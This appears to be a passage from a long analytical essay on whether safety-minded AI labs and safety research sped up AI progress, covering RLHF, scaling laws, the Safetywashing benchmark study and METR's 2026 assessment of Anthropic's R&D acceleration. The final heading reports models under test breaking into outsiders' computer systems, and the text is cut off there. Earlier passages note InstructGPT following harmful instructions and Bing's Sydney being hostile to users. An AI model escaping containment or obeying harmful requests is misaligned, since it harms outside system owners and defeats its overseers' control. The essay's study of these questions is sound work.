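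Nobody has produced a published promise in those terms. The closest is Anthropic's statement in *Core views on AI safety* that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, which expresses an aim but sets no limit. But in a fundraising document from the spring of 2023, which the press obtained, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. It is likely that Amodei described a policy he held at the time, that listeners took it for a commitment, and that the policy changed when the market did. The difference between a policy and a commitment may not matter much to anyone who invested or took a job because of what he said.

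### ChatGPT and Google

Anthropic's restraint may not have slowed its rivals. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders heard rumours in November 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and told their staff to launch one within weeks. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. If the report is right, rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot helped bring forward the release of ChatGPT.

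Google's reaction is the clearest case of one lab hurrying another. Mallaby happened to be proposing his book to Hassabis in the week that ChatGPT went viral. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, has Hassabis telling him, "This is war. They've parked the tanks in my front yard." The quotation is second-hand, but Google's actions in the following months fit it:

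- In December 2022 its managers declared a "code red", according to the New York Times.
- In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI.
- On 6 February, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, it announced a chatbot of its own, Bard.
- In April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind, after years in which the two had competed for computing power.

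The presentation matters most for the charge against the labs, as direct evidence that a company decided to take more risk because a rival had moved first. Microsoft, which was putting OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, meant to provoke such a reaction. That February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

Google already knew how to build a chatbot before ChatGPT was released. It had demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had let the public try only a restricted version. After ChatGPT's release, Google's executives told staff that the company had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a small company did. ChatGPT made Google more willing to release such systems and led it to give them a larger share of its people and chips. Releases sped up almost immediately. The effect on the underlying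 technology took longer and is harder to measure, but it is probably larger, since a company that reorganises its research around language models will also build better ones.

Other companies had released similar products or were close to doing so. Meta had put out a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA, frustrated by Google's caution, had left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public that September. Anthropic had Claude ready too. Neither of the released products came close to ChatGPT's success, so being early was not enough. Even so, if the question is only when a popular chatbot would have appeared without OpenAI, a delay of several months to two years seems more plausible than Remmelt Ellen's guess of at least a few years. His guess is easier to defend if it also covers GPT-3, because without OpenAI others might have had no large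 language model of that kind to imitate in 2020.

### xAI, a further repetition

Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. He launched its chatbot, Grok, only months later, according to Mint. He had now invested in DeepMind, funded OpenAI as a counterweight to it, and founded xAI as a rival to OpenAI. In the blog post that Fortune quotes, OpenAI's founders complained that he had told them they would fail and then started a competitor.

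xAI is weaker evidence than OpenAI that a new lab speeds up the others. By the time Grok appeared, Google, Meta, Microsoft and several Chinese companies were already racing, and one more entrant had less to change. But it does show how easily the reasoning in Altman's first email can be used again. Anyone who distrusts the present leader can conclude that AGI is coming anyway and that someone else should build it first.

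### Whether worry created the competitors

Worry about AGI and the wish to build it may both come from believing that AGI is possible soon. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy will neither fear it nor found a company to build it. Lab founders would then tend to be worried people even if the worry had no influence on their decisions. The emails are evidence that it did influence the founding of OpenAI, because they show Altman and Musk giving fear of Google as a reason to act. The evidence for DeepMind is weaker. Hassabis wanted to understand intelligence, and he might have founded the same company if nobody had ever written about the danger.

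Rivals' work at the time counts against the strongest form of the charge. Google, Facebook and Baidu had the money and the chips, and in 2017, more than two years before OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, Baidu's researchers published evidence that a neural network's errors fall predictably as its training data grows. But most of these companies' leaders were not aiming at AGI. For much of the 2010s, a large share of the people who took AGI seriously also worried about it, so their decisions to build it could have had an unusually large effect. The same decision has less effect now that so many rich companies share the goal.

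DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are closer to one confirmation that safety-minded founders start races than to four separate ones, because their foundings were connected. Musk had a hand in three of them, Tallinn invested in two, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Each new lab was a response to an earlier one, so without DeepMind the others might not have existed. The list also includes only labs that succeeded. It leaves out the Singularity Institute, which set out to build AI and never became a competitor, and the many other worried people who never founded anything. Meta and DeepSeek reached the frontier or came close to it without a founding story about safety.

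A long chain of causes is also less certain than any one of its links. Suppose someone is 80% sure that OpenAI would not have existed without worry about AGI, 70% sure that without OpenAI nobody would have released an equally popular chatbot within a year, and 90% sure that Google would not have hurried without such a chatbot. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%.

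It is also unclear what would have happened without OpenAI. If DeepMind had kept its lead inside Google, it might have had time for the careful pause Hassabis wanted. It might equally have lost its independence sooner, leaving one company with the power Musk feared. Google's product plans from before November 2022 would be better evidence than any founder's recollection, because they would show what the company meant to release, and when, while it still thought it had time.

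## Whether safety research has made AI more capable

A method that makes an AI system do what people want also makes the system easier to sell. Critics therefore suspect that safety research has brought AGI closer, even when the researchers did not want to speed it up. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano saw it as a first step towards aligning much more powerful systems. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

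### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue a text, which may not help the person who wrote it. When researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which began telling the story. They worked in three steps:

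1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts, counting some that came from customers.
2. The model gave between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. A second, smaller model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to raise its scores. A penalty for moving too far from the model produced in step 1 discouraged answers that scored well only because of flaws in the reward model.

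If the reward model scores one answer d points higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^−d). A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of two points means an 88% chance.

OpenAI tested the result on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. About 40 contractors compared the models' answers. They preferred those of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was first given a few worked examples.

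To check whether InstructGPT had just learned the tastes of the contractors who trained it, OpenAI hired others who had produced no training data. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones. The test prompts came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

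These comparisons measured which answers people liked, not what the models knew. On some standard tests of reading and translation, RLHF made the model worse, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They removed most of it by mixing in some of the original pre-training. RLHF therefore gave GPT-3 few new abilities but made its existing ones much easier to use. The last stage of training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. Competitors could read both this conclusion and the method.

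InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways but not in others. In tasks that called for using only the information provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Its output was less toxic than GPT-3's when it was asked to be respectful, but much more toxic when it was asked to be toxic. OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, so InstructGPT usually followed even harmful instructions.

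### Christiano's defence and the replies

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published nearly two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) still defended his work on the method. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have put the basic solutions into practice. More ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems, need the same machinery for learning from human judgements. RLHF also helps researchers produce realistic examples of failure, such as a model that misleads the people rating it.

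Christiano thought the harm was small. He wrote that imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what AI could do, making progress more abrupt when they found out. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

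Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Christiano posted *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, objected in the comments. He believed that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT's impact came more from its convenient chat window and a stronger underlying model than from RLHF, and that people had not noticed how good language models had become.

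OpenAI's products offered a rough test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. The two text-davinci models may also have differed in other ways, including their data.

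In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that was hostile to some of its users. Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. Someone else in the discussion thought Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. If Habryka was right, RLHF also prevented a good deal of bad behaviour, so Sydney also supports the defence.

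Habryka and Christiano eventually put numbers on their disagreement. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that ChatGPT's release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka put ChatGPT's effect at 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of it to RLHF, which makes RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Habryka was more worried that Microsoft and Google were now racing each other. All of these figures are guesses, and Christiano was assessing the effects of his own work.

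Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters because researchers can start on the next problem sooner. This is a fair answer, but a method that arrives early also has its commercial effects early, so his defence depends on what researchers did with the extra time. He conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, and that they turned out to need models about a hundred times larger. The extra years therefore helped alignment less than he had hoped.

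### The scaling laws paper

Christiano thought that safety researchers' help in training large language models in the first place was a better argument against them than RLHF. The two were connected. Amodei told an interviewer in 2019 that he wanted a model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with", according to Ellen's *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*. The early models were too weak for that. In a later conversation among Anthropic's founders, which Coconote transcribed by machine, one of them calls RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Chris Olah, another founder, said the safety team also wanted to forecast AI progress so that people would take its warnings seriously.

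*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made such forecasts possible. Four of its ten authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. The team trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that encode words and their positions. They measured each model's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts the next piece of text better. When computing power C was used as efficiently as possible, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11%, and this pattern held across several such increases.

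Besides letting a rival company estimate what a bigger budget would buy, the paper told it three useful things:

- It didn't need a secret design, because the shape of the network made little difference within a wide range.
- It should spend extra computing power mainly on size. With ten times as much, the best model would be about five times larger and would train on less than twice as much data.
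- The improvement showed no sign of levelling off at the largest sizes tested.

OpenAI's 2020 findings on scaling were most useful to companies with more chips than OpenAI, as Karpathy had feared its publications would be. But Baidu's researchers had published some of the same findings in 2017, and some of OpenAI's advice was wrong. DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, so anyone who had followed OpenAI's advice closely had built models that were too big for their data.

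The paper's clearest influence was on OpenAI itself. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic says that the scaling results helped justify the team's next project, GPT-3. Google could have acted on the paper at once but did not fully commit until ChatGPT succeeded. This suggests that demonstrations such as ChatGPT hurried rivals more than the equations did, although OpenAI might have been slower to produce them without the equations.

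### Safety scores that rise with capability

RLHF and the scaling laws are only two cases, and critics chose them because they had large effects. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues studied the field more systematically, asking whether researchers can use benchmarks, the standard tests of progress, to distinguish a safer model from one that is simply more capable.

They tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated how closely the models' safety ranking matched their capability ranking. A correlation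 of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated and −100% means they are exactly opposite. Higher scores were safer on every safety benchmark, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
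| MT-Bench | Conversation, as a proxy for what people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
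| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark above that level measures little beyond capability. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company can raise its score on these by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this "safetywashing". They criticise Google DeepMind for citing one part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety. The test's creators had included that part only to check whether models could answer the questions, and its correlation with capability was 76.8%.

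The study doesn't show that safety research made models more capable. A high correlation could arise without any safety research, because bigger models do better on ethics questions just as they do on chemistry questions. The study is better evidence about whether the safety gains make up for faster AI progress than about whether safety work causes it. Some of the gains a lab might claim in its defence would have come with any larger model, including one built by a reckless competitor.

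A correlation across many models also can't show whether a particular method works. TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on the benchmark about twice as often as GPT-3 models of the same size. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since a test that measured nothing meaningful would also have one. The study left out research on models' internal workings, which had no established benchmarks, and its models ranged from tiny ones to the best open-weight systems of early 2024. Today's frontier models are much more capable, and the correlations among them could be quite different.

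### Rules about what to publish

A lab can try to limit the spread of dangerous ideas by keeping some research private. MIRI adopted the strictest rule in 2018, deciding to withhold new results unless it had a specific reason to release them. In its charter that year, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published, while sharing safety research would become more important. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic, mainly to protect its competitive position.

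This kind of secrecy slows the spread of ideas whatever the motive, but a company that keeps secrets for commercial reasons will stop when doing so is no longer profitable. It also has little reason to hold back a result that would impress customers and investors.

Anthropic's policy of sharing safety research but generally not capabilities research is closer to what critics want, but it would not have stopped RLHF from spreading, because RLHF's inventors regarded it as safety research. Anthropic published its own RLHF study in 2022, together with much of the training data. The policy works only if the lab can tell the two kinds of research apart in advance, and Ren and colleagues found that researchers' intuitions about this are often wrong. They recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A lab could similarly check, before publishing a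 method, how much it improves a model's ordinary usefulness.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Labs have begun to use AI for alignment research. In 2025, Anthropic described agents that search models for hidden goals and other faults. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says AI could plausibly speed up its own development, in which case work on reducing the risks must speed up too, with help from AI. Using AI this way makes safety research harder to separate from capabilities research, because an AI that can run alignment experiments can probably also run experiments on making models more powerful.

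AI systems that automate research may help capabilities research more than safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety could be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. An AI system can try thousands of changes to a training program and keep those that improve a test score, but this does little for alignment if the available scores mostly track capability.

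*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that competition shortens the time researchers have to use each model for safety work. If labs replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long with each one. Stronger models may be better at research, but people need the safety methods before they build those models. The argument holds only if labs don't make up for the lost time by giving safety a larger share of their computing power, and the paper predicts that competition will push them to give it a smaller share.

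Successful safety research could also speed up AI development. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that unsolved alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because a lab can't make good use of an unsafe system to automate its research. Solving them would make each system less dangerous and let labs use it for more of the work of building the next one. RLHF had a similar effect on a smaller scale by making chatbots well behaved enough to sell.

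## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI development inside the labs

If AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, a lab's internal records should show that its development is speeding up. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic gave the evaluators at METR access to such records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably the main reason. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

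### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that team member's work.

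In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, measures of how efficient the training methods had become, staff numbers, internal surveys and the amount of code that employees and AI agents wrote. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

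The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of those unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. The result depends heavily on them. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump, when Anthropic built a model called Mythos. With the unreleased models included, the faster pace continues after the jump.

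### The capability index

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to put models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. The index gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty, so that the gap between the two predicts the model's result on that test as closely as possible. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, dating unreleased ones by the day most employees got access, and compared the slope of the line before and after October 2025.

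The later slope was 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. One assumption, about how task difficulty is distributed, affects how many points a gain at the top of the scale is worth. By changing it, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Many of Anthropic's tests are also close to saturated, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right, so they are a poor measure of how much better a new model is.

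Anthropic had published lower figures shortly before. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document issued with the model in September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. In the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR attributed the difference to its own inclusion of newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

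METR judges that progress is now about twice as fast as before, based partly on evidence that is not public. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, such as a programming problem with a checkable answer. Progress on less well-specified work may have sped up less, or it may have sped up more. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, even though scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster.

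### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the increase in speed, which is much less than 80% of all progress. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 28.5, or 1.9 times as much. AI would account for 80% of the 13.5-point increase, or 10.8 points, and other causes for the remaining 2.7. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of METR's wider range and for an AI share of 50%, because METR is more confident that AI accounts for most of the acceleration than that its share is 80%.

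| Speed relative to the old rate | Points a year | Excess over 15 | AI's part at 80% | AI's part at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 19.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.25 |
| 1.9 times | 28.5 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 6.75 |
| 3 times | 45 | 30 | 24 | 15 |

METR saw the figures for training and is confident that computing power, the most obvious rival explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic trains each generation of models with much more computing power, but under scaling laws like those OpenAI published in 2020, multiplying it by the same factor every year produces fairly steady gains. Computing power could explain the acceleration only if that yearly factor had grown.

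Other causes are harder to exclude. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Rodriguez reports that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. The timing also points to AI, because the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

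AI might be speeding up development by letting researchers try more ideas. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. People still direct the work, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although staff described early signs of such contributions.

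Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own productivity in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. In October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress.

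Even if the poll is accurate, it could be consistent with METR's estimate. If a research project is half programming and analysis and half waiting for training runs, making the first half 12 times faster cuts the total time to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54% of what it was. The project then goes about 1.8 times as fast.

An earlier claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive drew a similar objection. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, taken literally, this meant Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI help if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He considered a gain that large very unlikely. But he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and after METR's report he said he had been seriously wrong.

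### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. It took out most of METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction affected them. METR says the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

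Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement.

The second reason fits Anthropic's older policy of keeping capabilities research private, and critics who blame labs for spreading ideas should welcome it. But the redactions also protect a company that was preparing to sell shares, and outsiders cannot tell how many were necessary for safety. Because an outside team saw the data, the evidence is stronger than Anthropic's word alone, but it is weaker than a published study that other researchers could repeat.

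### The labs' own figures

Anthropic has published several other measures of AI's role in its work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's products and systems in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Claude also succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of how much a model can speed up some training code, the result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. No outside party has audited these figures.

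In September, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which means doing the work from start to finish under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also gives little indication of how important each piece of work was. Claude could lead a quarter of the research by doing many routine projects, which would fit with METR's finding that Claude could not yet make the most important contributions alone.

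OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. In September OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to work on. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. These figures describe what the systems can do, but do not show whether OpenAI is producing better models faster than before. Its next target is an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment, by March 2028.

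### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for automated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reaches this threshold if it either has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or can "observe or expect" its rate of progress to double, giving two years' worth of progress in one. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

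For the second route, Anthropic compares its pace both with the fastest sustained progress it has made without significant help from AI and with the progress it would expect now without that help. The two comparisons can give different answers. In the worked example, the index rises by 28.5 points a year, which is 1.9 times the old rate of 15. Without the 10.8 points that come from AI, it would now rise by 17.7 points a year, and 28.5 is only 1.6 times that. Someone could accept METR's central estimate and still believe that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

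Anthropic's case for being below the threshold began to weaken in the spring. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with crudely worded answer options, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model.

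In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. But in the private version of the report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher.

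METR compared the two versions in a companion to its November report. It calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" described this better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of its report, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

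Anthropic changed its position within weeks, in the documents it filed for its sale of shares. Zinner traces the changes:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

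A day before the last filing, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that Anthropic did not think the model met the threshold but was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which is about the direction of the company's research rather than one model.

Letting expectations count is sensible because test scores lag behind research, and a lab that waited for proof from them would take precautions late. But a decision based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic removed forecasts for future models from METR's report. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy.

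### A single jump or a lasting change

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets METR's line of scores differently. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and a much bigger run can bring a one-off jump in capability. Rodriguez reports that when Ord allows for this jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. In the worked example, the jump would account for 7.5 of the year's 28.5 points, leaving an underlying rate of 21 points a year.

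Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had already raised this possibility about Mythos Preview, an early version of the model. If Anthropic had just built a larger class of model, its progress might slow again once its computing power returned to trend. Anthropic might also have tuned its models to its own tests, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, tried to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale to see whether the jump was as large as it looked. In a September essay, he asked where the "intelligence explosion" was and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

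The later unreleased models continued the steeper trend, which is evidence against a single jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, says METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. He may be right, but sceptics can't examine the unpublished evidence. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, did a partial check with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced that it was right.

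METR's own estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, which gives sceptics another argument. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later change look larger than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to standard tests than its rivals' models, in which case the comparison understates Anthropic's progress.

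To assess whether the acceleration will continue, METR looked for limits on algorithms, computing power and data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It found none that seemed significant, but its view changed several times and it is not confident. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR have written about the economics of AI speeding up its own development, and whether this feedback loop could be strong enough to sustain itself.

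Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months to build. If each generation needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the next two take 9 months and then less than 7, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much work, they take 18 months and then 27, and progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the research. Research speed doubles in the first year in both cases, so measuring that doubling can't show which one is happening.

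### One lab's speed and the speed of the field

METR compared Anthropic with the company's own past, which does not measure its counterfactual effect on when AGI arrives. Fast progress inside one lab could change that date a lot or hardly at all.

Suppose Anthropic and its best rival start level, and Anthropic's models then improve by 28.5 points in a year. If the rival's models still improve by 15, Anthropic ends the year 13.5 points ahead. The rival would need almost 11 months to make that up, so Anthropic would have brought that level of capability forward by almost 11 months. If the rival has also learned to use AI in its research and its models improve by 27 points, Anthropic's lead is only 1.5 points, or about three weeks, even though its internal acceleration is the same.

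METR got a lower estimate when it included all developers, which fits the second case better, at least if Anthropic was partly catching up. A proper test would need similar records from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and evidence of whether either sped up because of Anthropic.

The charge also depends on whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR reached any conclusion.

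## Incidents in which models under test or in training reached outside systems

The faster a lab builds more powerful models, the less time it has to learn how to contain them. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and reportedly Google and Meta broke into outsiders' computer systems during tests run by the labs or their contractors, not through customers misusing a product.

### The attack on Hugging Face

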